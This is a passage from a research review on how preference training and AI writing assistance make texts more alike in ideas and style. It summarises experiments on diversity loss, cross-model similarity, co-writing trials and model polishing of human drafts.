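π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

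The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Putting the biased reward into this formula produces a factor of exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is the same as π_ref^(α/β). The noise term is equal for every answer to the same request, so it disappears in the rescaling. This leaves

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

If α is zero, the exponent is 1 and only quality changes the probabilities. A positive α raises the exponent above 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

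If the three complaint openings are equally good, the quality term cancels, and if α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each square by 0.38 gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two customers get the same opening rises from 38% to 50%, even though no rater thought one opening was better than another.

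The bias matters even when the openings are not equally good, because an unusual opening has to be much better than the usual one to become more likely. Without the bias, "Can you explain" would become more likely than "I am writing to complain" if its true quality were higher by more than 0.92β. With an exponent of 2, its quality would have to be higher by more than 1.83β, twice as much.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when the researchers measured typicality with one base model and 0.65 when they used another, each with a margin of 0.07.

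This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't prove that the preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and if clearer writing is also more predictable, α would partly reflect real quality. The estimates also can't be used directly in the exponent, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer.

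### Where the variety disappears

Researchers can test the effect of training more directly when a developer releases a copy of the model from each stage. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Tulu 3 family of models by having each version continue poems. Diversity, measured as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between continuations, fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training.

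Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of another open model, Olmo 3, on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories and mathematics. The Think version was fine-tuned on worked answers from just two other models. The Instruct version had further fine-tuning on examples from a wider range of sources.

| Model | Diversity lost by the end of supervised fine-tuning | Further loss in preference training |
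|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, poems | 54% | 22% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 38% | 23% |

All the losses are shares of the base model's diversity. Preference training reduced diversity in each case, as expected from Zhang and colleagues' argument, but supervised fine-tuning reduced it more. Think lost far more than Instruct during supervised fine-tuning, so the choice of examples seems to matter a great deal. Many of Olmo's examples came from other companies' chatbots, which had probably been through preference training, so Olmo may have inherited some of their narrowness.

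Some of the lost variety was bad writing. Karouzos and colleagues used a language model to compare stories, and it chose those from the fully trained versions over the base model's more than 97% of the time. A version that skipped both supervised fine-tuning and preference training kept almost all of the base model's diversity in stories, but its stories won only about half the time.

It is less clear that these stages make the wording more alike. Karouzos and colleagues found that the variety of words and phrases stayed the same or rose while the variety of meaning fell. For Think's stories, the phrase score went up from 0.23 to 0.80 as the meaning score went down from 0.54 to 0.20. The fully trained model was telling much the same story in different words. (The phrase score compares the number of distinct phrases with the number expected by chance.)

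In news paragraphs, however, Gude and colleagues found that newer models tuned to follow instructions varied less in both grammar and word types than older base models, while the journalists' own writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the newer models came from different families and, unlike the base models, received explicit instructions to write a paragraph of two or three sentences. The newer models also avoided names, dates and measurements, perhaps because their developers had trained them to be careful about facts. Leaving out these details also removes some grammatical constructions.

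Most of these experiments also give a model the same request many times. People who paste in their own drafts give it different material, which should make the results more varied. The experiments show how strongly a model tends toward the same answers when it has no information about the writer, but they probably overstate how similar it would make three different complaints.

### Similar models from different companies

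If each company's model had its own habits, writers could stay different by using different chatbots. The evidence on this differs between what the models write about and how they write it.

Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between the answers of different models. When they asked for a short description of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Alibaba models produced an identical motto for a page about success and wealth. Across 25 models, most metaphors about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver.

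Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because random pairs usually answer different questions. They looked instead at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models, and 20–32% were above 0.8. Two texts can therefore score high just because they answer the same question.

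The criticism doesn't remove the whole effect. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 more recent models, and 80.5% of them used a river. They say time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it exaggerates the general pattern. Neither study asked people for metaphors, and people would quite possibly choose rivers most often too.

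In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. For the main comparison between models and people, they used only seven models, each from a different company, so that closely related models wouldn't affect the result. They measured variety as the average cosine distance between answers.

| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
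| List unusual uses for an object, such as a fork | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were less varied than people's on every test, although individually they were about as original. The gap in variety narrowed but didn't disappear when Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses for the objects (0.708 for models and 0.850 for people). This is strong evidence that the models had similar ideas, but not that they write similar prose. Wenger and Kenett chose tests with almost no sentences in them to keep shared habits of phrasing from affecting the results.

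Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured wording and meaning separately. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 questions, and compared them on 25 measures with the formula

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_inter is the average distance between different models' answers to the same question, D_intra is the distance between one model's answers to the same question, and D_random is the distance between random pairs of answers. If N is 1, switching to another model makes no more difference than asking the same model again. If N is 0, different models' answers to the same question are as far apart as random pairs.

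| What the measure compares | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.905 |
| Mix of emotions | 0.797 |
| Use of function words | 0.704 |
| Punctuation | 0.507 |
| Shared word sequences (Rouge-L) | 0.505 |
| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | 0.332 |
| Opening formulas | 0.115 |
| Closing formulas | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words", so the choice of chatbot still matters for style. Two people who use different models may well make the same points in a similar emotional tone, but their texts will probably open and end differently and share fewer phrases than if both had used the same model. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether models differ in style as much as people do. Qiu and colleagues also used small or inexpensive models to limit the cost of collecting so many answers, and the companies' largest models may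 behave differently.

The trend over time also depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average embedding distance between different providers' lists of unusual uses fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For ordinary open-ended questions, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The study used only embeddings, so its result is mainly about meaning.

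Qiu and colleagues found a similar fall in embedding distance across 15 models released from 2024 to 2026, but the models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the distance between them changed significantly. They diverged most in lexical diversity and in their opening and closing formulas, and became more alike in their use of lists. The answers from each individual model also became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures where that similarity changed. An office where everyone uses the same chatbot may therefore face more pressure toward one style than it did in 2024, even though chatbots as a group have become easier to tell apart.

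Researchers don't know why different companies' models are so similar in content. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web data, similar designs, the same next-token objective and similar tuning. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data suppliers, or training on text from other companies' models, but say the exact causes are unclear because companies keep their training details private. According to Dolan, Wenger began by suspecting that shared internet data would produce similar models. These explanations are all plausible, but comparing finished models can't show which are correct. A direct test would be to train several models that differ only in their data or only in their tuning.

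Qiu and colleagues followed Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 through the same training stages. The embedding distance between the two fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training. Their wording also became more alike, but their headings and opening formulas became less so. Preference training may therefore help explain why models give similar answers, but it doesn't simply give them all the same style.

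### A default tone

Many people think chatbot prose is relentlessly upbeat. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which messages of thanks and recognition at work were longer and more positive when people wrote them with ChatGPT's help than when they wrote alone. Hatch and colleagues also found a difference in sentiment between ChatGPT's and therapists' replies to 18 descriptions of couples in difficulty.

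Neither result is strong evidence of a model's default tone. Thank-you messages are meant to be positive. Hatch and colleagues told ChatGPT to validate both partners' emotions and to fall back on "unconditional positive regard" if other methods failed, and they picked the best of several replies. A therapist given the same instructions might have written more warmly too.

Evidence from other kinds of writing is mixed. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models edit essays, the essays gained negative words as well as positive ones. Hong Kong students' writing with newer models was more positive, but this may reflect its genre or better spelling. The evidence that different models have a similar emotional tone is stronger. In Qiu and colleagues' data, the distance between the mixes of emotions in two answers was 0.062 for the same model, 0.115 for different models and 0.325 for random pairs. Changing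 the model therefore made much less difference than changing the question, but these figures don't show whether the shared tone was positive.

A model's tendency to write positively would make writers more alike only if it pulled their drafts toward the same level of positivity, rather than making each one more positive by the same amount. Comparing model prose with human prose can't distinguish between these cases. Doing so requires sentiment scores from before and after the model's revisions, for drafts that began with different moods.

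### What people ask for and accept

A model's habits affect a person's writing only if the person keeps the model's words, and small differences in how often people do so can have a large effect. Suppose two colleagues would never choose the same opening by themselves, and a model suggests the three complaint openings with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If each colleague accepts the model's suggestion 80% of the time, both accept 64% of the time, and their openings match in about half of those cases, or 32% of all cases. If each accepts half as often, 40% of the time, their openings match in only 8% of cases, a quarter as many.

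Writers are likely to accept many of a model's suggestions. The 830 people in Hatch and colleagues' study generally rated ChatGPT's replies above the therapists', and people also preferred the workplace messages written with ChatGPT's help. If the paid raters in preference training like familiar text, writers presumably like it too when a model suggests it. The same taste could then narrow the wording twice, once when raters shape the model and again when writers decide what to keep.

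This is an inference from what readers and raters like, not a test of whether writers accept the model's suggestions. Abdulhai and colleagues' comparison of heavy users with people who had no model is closer to such a test, but the heavy users chose how much to let the model write. A direct test would give everyone the same model and randomly vary how easy its suggestions are to accept.

Similar requests are another likely cause. Someone who types "write a polite complaint about a bank fee" supplies almost nothing personal, so the model has to fill in the structure, the tone and most of the wording. Jiang and colleagues used questions from real conversations, all between 15 and 200 characters long, so their results apply best to short requests like this. Models repeated whole phrases even when they received differently worded versions of the same question.

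Asking models for originality makes their answers somewhat more varied. When Wenger and Kenett told models to be as novel and bold as possible and offered an imaginary $200 prize, the variety of the uses they suggested for objects rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it slightly, to 0.492. Schaeffer and colleagues are more optimistic about prompting, which they found reliably made answers more diverse. The researchers wrote the prompts in both studies, so the results show what instructions can do but not what ordinary users ask for.

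People may also imitate chatbot prose they have only read, as Sourati and colleagues believe. This is the hardest of these causes to test, because a rise in the words that chatbots use often could come from people copying their style or pasting in their text, and the finished page looks the same in both cases. To separate the two, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read either chatbot or human prose, then have them write without access to a model.

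## Do people who write with a model produce more similar texts?

In most controlled experiments, people who write with a language model produce texts that are slightly more alike than those of people who write alone. The evidence is stronger for ideas than for wording. The effect seems to depend heavily on how much of the model's text people keep.

### Two early experiments

In one of the earliest experiments, Padmakumar and He collected 300 essays of around 300 words on ten opinion topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In two of the three conditions, writers could press the tab key to see five possible continuations of their text. These came from either GPT-3, a base model, or InstructGPT, which OpenAI had put through preference training. Writers asked for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepted one around 70% of the time with either model.

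To compare ideas, Padmakumar and He had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much wording the lists shared. They also counted repeated phrases in the essays themselves.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text that came from the model | none | 36% | 32% |
| Similarity of key points (Rouge-L) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
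| Key points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Five-word phrases that repeated an earlier one | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

Key points in essays written with InstructGPT were 8% more similar than in essays people wrote alone, and the full essays were also more similar in wording. The share of distinct key points was lowest with InstructGPT at every similarity threshold the researchers tried for counting two points as the same. GPT-3 did not significantly increase similarity, although its similarity scores were also higher than when people wrote alone, and 100 essays per condition could easily miss a small effect.

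Writers took about the same amount of text from each model, so heavier use can't explain why only InstructGPT made their texts clearly more similar. The most likely explanation is that its suggestions were less varied, which fits the evidence that preference training narrows a model's output. The text that writers typed themselves was as varied as when they worked alone, so they don't seem to have started writing like the model during a session.

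Repeated phrases more than doubled, but nearly 98% of the five-word phrases in the InstructGPT essays were still unique. Someone who read only a few of the essays would probably not notice the difference.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested what happens when a model supplies only an idea and people write the story themselves. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each person to work alone, to have the option of asking GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, or to have the option of asking for up to five.

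Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding, calculated its cosine similarity to the average embedding of the other stories in its group, and multiplied the result by 100. Access to one idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores among people who wrote alone spanned 8.1 points, so they describe the increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. This can easily be misread as the stories becoming 10.7% more similar. The range also depends entirely on the highest and lowest scores, so it isn't a very stable basis for comparison.

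The comparison is sound because it includes everyone who had access, even the 12% who never asked for an idea. Stories in both groups with access were also about 5% closer to the model's ideas than solo stories were to a randomly chosen idea on the same topic, which suggests that writers stayed near their starting point. Offering more ideas from the same model didn't clearly help.

Another 600 people, who didn't know which writers had access to a model, rated the stories. They rated stories by writers who could get up to five ideas from the model as 8.1% more novel than those written without it, and also better written and more enjoyable, though no funnier. Writers who scored as least creative on a word-association test gained the most. The model's ideas therefore helped writers individually but made the stories as a whole less varied. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma.

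Their experiment is good evidence that the stories became more alike in content. It is much weaker evidence about style, because the embeddings mostly capture meaning and the writers composed their own sentences. The readers' ratings are averages, so they don't show whether the stories became more alike in mood.

### Writing with a chatbot

In a trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 could ask GPT-4o mini for a full draft, a better sentence or just an opinion. The researchers classed 27 of the 55 as heavy users. The other 28 had the model write less than 40% of their text, and 12 of these refused to use it to write the essay at all.

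Heavy users were 68.9% more likely than the 45 people who had no model to write an essay that took no side, as judged by another language model. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the solo essays were neutral, for example, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice. They were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone, which may partly explain why people use models this way.

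This comparison isn't randomised, because people chose how heavily to use the model, and the effect of access alone may be much smaller. If the light users stayed neutral as often as the people without a model, the increase across all 55 people with access would be about 34%, half the published figure. A trial of 100 people could easily fail to detect an increase of that size.

The trial is also weaker evidence of convergence than it first appears. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays form a tight cluster, while the light users' essays are mixed in with the solo ones. But the map was made with t-SNE, which doesn't reliably preserve distances, so a cluster's size is a poor measure of how much its essays vary. By definition, much of the heavy users' text also came from GPT-4o mini, so the cluster may mostly show that one model gives similar answers to the same question.

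On average, essays written with the model had about half as many pronouns as the solo essays and a third more adjectives, which suggests a shift from personal experience to impersonal argument. This is a marked change in average style, but it is not evidence that the essays varied less.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) measured similarity more thoroughly in two larger trials. In one, 200 people wrote a short story of 250–350 words, and in the other, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100–125 words for a digital camera. Half the people in each trial had a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini beside their text editor. Those with the chatbot had to send it at least one message but didn't have to use anything it wrote. The story writers planned their plots before they got access, so the chatbot didn't supply their first ideas.

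Jo and Raghavan compared the texts using seven embedding models. In each of the two trials, they separately tested people promised a bonus for originality and people promised one for technical quality, which made 28 tests in total. In 19 of these, people with the chatbot wrote significantly more similar texts than people without it. Unlike Padmakumar and He, they accounted for pairs that share a text, which makes this result more trustworthy.

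The results for wording were different. The chatbot's first full drafts were very alike, and many of its stories began with "I woke up in". On measures of shared wording, these drafts were on average 36% more similar than the texts people submitted. By the end of the story trial, the difference in wording between people with and without the chatbot had almost disappeared. It remained significant in the pitch trial, probably because there are only so many ways to describe the same camera in 125 words.

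The story trial is therefore an exception to the general pattern, at least for wording. Jo and Raghavan tested only whether the chatbot made texts more alike, so they could have missed an increase in variety. The stories still became more alike on the embedding measures, which the researchers take as a sign of similar narrative structure and style. Some of the embedding models are designed to capture style, but others mostly capture meaning, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining similarity is in style or meaning.

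### How much of the model's text people keep

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) treats homogenisation as a problem of how people and a model divide the work. Jo and Raghavan's data support this view. They estimated how much of each text came from the chatbot by searching for word sequences that first appeared in its replies rather than in the writer's request. Most people kept either a great deal of the chatbot's text or very little.

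Story writers who kept little of the chatbot's text wrote stories about as varied as those of people without a chatbot, even though they sent it an average of nearly three messages each. Those who kept a lot wrote stories much more similar to one another. Asking a chatbot for help therefore doesn't necessarily make people's writing more similar, though the writers again chose how much to keep.

The bonuses provide better evidence because they were randomly assigned. In the pitch trial, the typical chatbot user took 87% of their text from the chatbot when the bonus was for technical quality, but 67% when it was for originality. Pitches in the originality group were also significantly more varied on six of the seven embedding models, though still less varied than pitches by people who wrote alone. The story trial found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant.

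Editing seems to have done more for variety than putting extra effort into requests. Story writers with the originality bonus spent up to 50% longer writing messages to the chatbot, with no matching gain in variety. Their stories began to diverge from those of other chatbot users about 12 minutes into the session, when many people had moved from requesting drafts to editing them. In the pitch trial, people with the originality bonus put hardly any extra effort into their requests but still wrote more varied pitches.

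Experience with AI didn't help people avoid the shared style. Those who kept more of the chatbot's text rated their experience of writing with AI higher than those who kept less (1.84 versus 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4). People who like chatbot prose may simply use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that practice makes people more dependent. But it gives some reason to doubt that the problem will disappear as people get used to the tools.

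Short comments from a model may also make people's ideas more similar. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* describes a trial in which 247 people wrote two essays, some with an assistant that gave feedback in messages of up to 50 words. The average cosine similarity between the essays' key points was 0.735 for people without help and 0.748 for people with one assistant. Two assistants with different roles left it almost unchanged. A permutation test suggests that chance would produce a gap as large as 0.013 about 3% of the time.

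The researchers in this trial recruited 419 people and excluded those who failed an attention check or wrote fewer than 40 words in either essay. Reaching 40 words may be easier with an assistant, so the remaining groups may not be entirely comparable. The researchers also measured only ideas, not wording.

### The average effect across studies

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. A shorter conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334. This means that the difference between the groups was about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random text from the AI group would have a higher score than a random text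 from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

The effect was statistically significant and held up when the researchers varied their methods. Publication bias, journals' tendency to prefer positive results, didn't explain it. Because several effect sizes came from the same study, the researchers used a three-level model, which separates variation within studies from variation between them.

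An average over such different experiments is a poor guide to any one kind of writing. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the analysis covered four kinds of task: open-ended creativity tests, generating ideas for a specific problem (such as how to improve public transport), writing, and visual art. The effect was strongest for generating ideas for a specific problem, and there was no strong evidence that it differed among the other three.

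One plausible reason is that people rely more on a model's suggestions when a task has fewer sensible answers. Jo and Raghavan similarly found that wording converged in the camera pitches but not in the stories. Many everyday texts are more like the pitches than the stories. A complaint about a bank fee, for example, has a clear purpose and must include certain facts, so experiments on fiction may underestimate how much a shared model affects complaints.

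In their meta-analysis, De Rooij and Biskjaer define homogenisation as reduced diversity of meanings. Many of the included studies measured it by the distance between embeddings, while others asked experts to judge how varied the ideas were. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence about content but only indirect evidence about style.

### Results that point the other way

Some experiments have found that AI makes people's wording more varied. In three controlled experiments, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues found that using AI increased the variety of words but reduced the variety of ideas (*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*). An earlier version, *Impersonal Statements*, also found a greater variety of words in AI-assisted essays.

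According to the newspaper To Vima, students in these experiments uploaded college admissions essays they had written before 2022, then used AI either to revise them or to generate new ones. In both cases, vocabulary became more varied and ideas became less varied, but the revised essays differed more from one another than the generated ones did. This fits Jo and Raghavan's finding that people's texts are more alike when the writers keep more of the chatbot's wording.

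Moon and colleagues' results can be reconciled with those of Padmakumar and He, whose writers repeated more phrases when they used InstructGPT. Each essay can have a rich vocabulary and still share more phrases with other essays. Similarly, van Nuenen's rewrites each gained vocabulary but grew more alike as a group. Moon and colleagues' results are a good reason not to claim that AI impoverishes people's vocabulary, but they don't show that the writers' styles stayed different.

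They also found that in people's own writing, more varied vocabulary tends to go with more varied ideas, but in model writing this relationship was weaker or reversed. A teacher or researcher who treats varied vocabulary as a sign of varied thinking would therefore be more likely to misjudge texts that people wrote with a model.

The lack of a clear effect from GPT-3 has limited relevance now because most people use chatbots that have had preference training. Jo and Raghavan's null result deserves more weight because their story trial used a recent chatbot and compared wording in several ways.

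### After people stop using the model

If people pick up a model's habits, their work might stay similar even after they stop using it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested this with 61 university students. On each of seven days, the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and suggested new features for a product. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on days 1 and 7. On days 2 to 6, 31 randomly chosen students used it and the other 30 did not. In a follow-up survey on day 30, all of them listed uses for another object, again without ChatGPT.

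The researchers measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the students' answers. For the lists of uses, the averages were as follows.

| | Students who never used ChatGPT | Students who used it on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The gap in similarity between the groups was about 0.13 while one group had ChatGPT, but fell to 0.03 on day 7, as soon as the students worked alone. Liu and colleagues stress that some of the gap remained and that it was statistically significant on day 30. By then, the higher creativity ratings that students had earned with ChatGPT had mostly disappeared, so some of the added similarity may have outlasted the improvement in creativity.

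However, the gap doubled between day 7 and day 30, when the experiment provided no ChatGPT. This is odd, because a lasting habit would be more likely to fade than to grow. The object was different on day 30, and some objects may lead to more similar answers. Students who had got used to ChatGPT may also have kept using it for other work during the month. And because the last test was a survey rather than a lab session, it was presumably harder to make sure that nobody used ChatGPT to answer it.

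Liu and colleagues also placed the lists of uses on a two-dimensional map and calculated the area each group covered, with mixed results. They write that the ChatGPT group's answers were still more tightly packed on day 7, but they report an area of 0.22 for both groups. By day 30, the areas were 0.15 for the ChatGPT group and 0.23 for the other group. With around 30 students in each group, a few unusual answers could change these figures considerably.

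The meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the similarity persists when people later work without AI. But Dolan notes that only a small group of studies tested this, and de Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence preliminary. The possibility should be taken seriously, but the evidence doesn't establish that using a chatbot for a few days permanently narrows people's thinking.

There is even less evidence that writing style stays similar. Liu and colleagues counted the strings of characters that students' answers had in common, which is closer to measuring wording. While one group used ChatGPT, its product suggestions shared three to four times as much text as the other group's. On day 7, they shared 38% more, compared with slightly less on day 1. The count doesn't appear to adjust for length, so longer answers could account for part of the difference. Most of the shared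 wording had gone by day 7, which is consistent with students mainly copying ChatGPT's text rather than learning to write like it.

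## What happens to style and feeling when a model edits a finished draft?

When one model polishes drafts by many people, the edited texts usually vary less in style than the originals, especially if the model edits heavily. Editing reduces some differences in feeling but not others. In the most detailed study so far, one model that edited heavily removed most of the difference between mild and hostile messages, but a program could still tell positive messages from negative ones as well as before.

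### How much styles converge

Sourati and colleagues tested polishing on 1,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. Three models rewrote each text, following one instruction to rephrase it and another to give it the best syntax and grammar and make any other necessary revisions. The table shows how the variance of writing complexity changed.

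| Model | Instruction | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro | Grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Grammar | +23% | −24% |

Variance fell in 11 of the 12 cases, and 10 of these falls were statistically significant. The published range of 21–50% excludes the two smallest falls and the one rise. The rise came when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, and it was significant on only one of the study's two statistical tests.

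The rewrites kept most of the meaning. The researchers checked this by comparing embeddings, and four of them also read 20 stories alongside their rewrites, rating the similarity of meaning at an average of 2.97 out of 3.

Other kinds of writing gave less consistent results. With GPT-3.5, speeches from the US Congress became less varied under all 12 instructions tested. But Facebook posts became more varied under four of them, including requests for natural English and for plain language. The variety of student essays hardly changed when the model rephrased them or corrected their grammar. Sourati and colleagues conclude that the exact instruction makes no difference to the overall effect. Their figures support the weaker claim that convergence is usual but depends on the text and the request.

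Van Nuenen ran a similar test in March 2026 with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 300 personal stories. Variance fell in 78% of the stylistic features with Claude, 74% with Gemini and 60% with GPT-5.4. About half would fall by chance if rewriting had no effect on variety, so the GPT-5.4 figure is weak evidence by itself. But the stories' average distance from their common centre also shrank with every model, by 0.22 to 0.36 standard deviations. The newer models therefore still made people's styles converge, though the effects are small by the usual convention.

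In another of van Nuenen's tests, a program tried to match each rewritten story to its original by picking the original closest in style. It succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

This shows that rewriting hides a writer's stylistic traces, but it is weak evidence of convergence, because a mean shift would also cause the program to make errors. In the earlier example of five complaints, polishing raised the formality scores from 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 to 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10. The complaint that now scores 5 originally scored 3, so the program would wrongly match it to the writer whose original scored 5, even though the five complaints differ from one another as much as before.

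### A shared direction

There is strong evidence that editing by a model shifts the average style of drafts. Van Nuenen chose 13 features for the main analysis, and all three models changed each one in the same direction. On average, commas became 67% more frequent, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns fell by 9%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking a model to "rewrite" a story changed it about as much as asking for an improvement, so the shift doesn't depend on the user requesting better prose.

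The narrators also seemed more distant from their own experience. The rewrites used more phrases such as "looking back" and more abstract nouns, but fewer verbs of action and perception and fewer words such as "because". These changes were smaller than those in vocabulary and punctuation.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared models' edits of 86 student essays about self-driving cars with the students' own revisions. They plotted embeddings of each draft and its revision on a two-dimensional map, with an arrow from the draft to the revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. When GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same drafts, the arrows were longer, pointed in much the same direction as one another, and ended in a part of the map that contained no student essays.

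Abdulhai and colleagues call the edited essays less diverse, but arrows like these could reflect a change in the average without any loss of diversity. The arrows do show that models from three companies shift essays in the same direction, and that students revising their own work don't.

The essays moved in a common direction even when the models corrected only grammar, but much less than when the models made "minimal edits". Without the experts' feedback, GPT-5 mini shifted the essays by 0.051 when correcting grammar and by 0.240 when making minimal edits. For Gemini, the shifts were 0.039 and 0.347.

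The "minimal" edits replaced a great deal of the drafts' wording. The models were told to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which could lead a model to replace everything. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far the word frequencies in each revision differed from those in the draft, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude's scored 0.48 for a general revision and at least 0.57 for a "minimal" one.

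The shift from grammar corrections was about three times as large when the model also received the experts' feedback. That feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so it conflicted with the request to fix grammar. The finding that grammar correction changes an essay's meaning is therefore strongest in the condition that least resembles ordinary grammar correction. Small edits can still do harm, as when a grammar edit reversed a student's conclusion about self-driving cars.

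General revisions made the essays much less personal. The models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, while the students typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%. One student had joked that self-driving cars sounded like something out of *Back to the Future*. Gemini, told to expand on the draft's ideas, dropped the film and wrote about "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement". Revising a model's draft by hand also leaves the text closer to the model's style than to unaided writing, according to *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026).

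### More emotional words

If polishing flattened feeling, one might expect edited texts to contain fewer emotional words. Abdulhai and colleagues found the opposite. When models revised the students' essays, the share of positive words rose by 37–54% and the share of negative words by 24–38%, while the students' own revisions changed either by less than 5%. (The paper's introduction speaks of a rough doubling, which is more than these figures support.)

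Part of the increase probably comes from cutting other words, as in van Nuenen's rewrites. But even if pronouns and determiners such as "the" made up a fifth of each draft and the models removed half of them, the share of every other word would rise by only about 11%. So the models do seem to have added emotional words, though readers wouldn't necessarily find the essays more emotional.

Sourati and colleagues found that the kind of emotional language changed as well. The rewritten texts had far fewer swear words and conversational words such as "yeah" and "um", and more words for positive emotion and sadness. The texts also differed less in how often they used words from most of the categories checked, even though some kinds of emotional language became more common on average.

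Word counts can miss feeling that comes from the structure of a sentence. In one of van Nuenen's examples, a person describes a break-up in a long, breathless run of clauses. GPT-5.4 kept "absolutely broken" and "hurts so much", so a dictionary-based count of emotional words would show most of the emotion intact. But it also split the clauses into tidy sentences and changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying", which made the writer sound fairly composed.

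### Polishing as a channel from writer to reader

A better test is whether a reader can still tell how the writer felt. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) treats polishing as a channel that carries a signal, such as the writer's hostility, to the reader. A noisy or distorting channel makes that hostility harder to judge, even if the polished text is clear and fluent.

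The study examined six social signals in short English texts that people had already rated: the intensity of an emotion in a tweet, the politeness of a request, the toxicity of an online comment, irony in tweets, and the empathy and distress in people's reactions to news stories. A tweet's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) and its topic served as controls, because polishing should not change them. The full dataset contained 33,841 messages.

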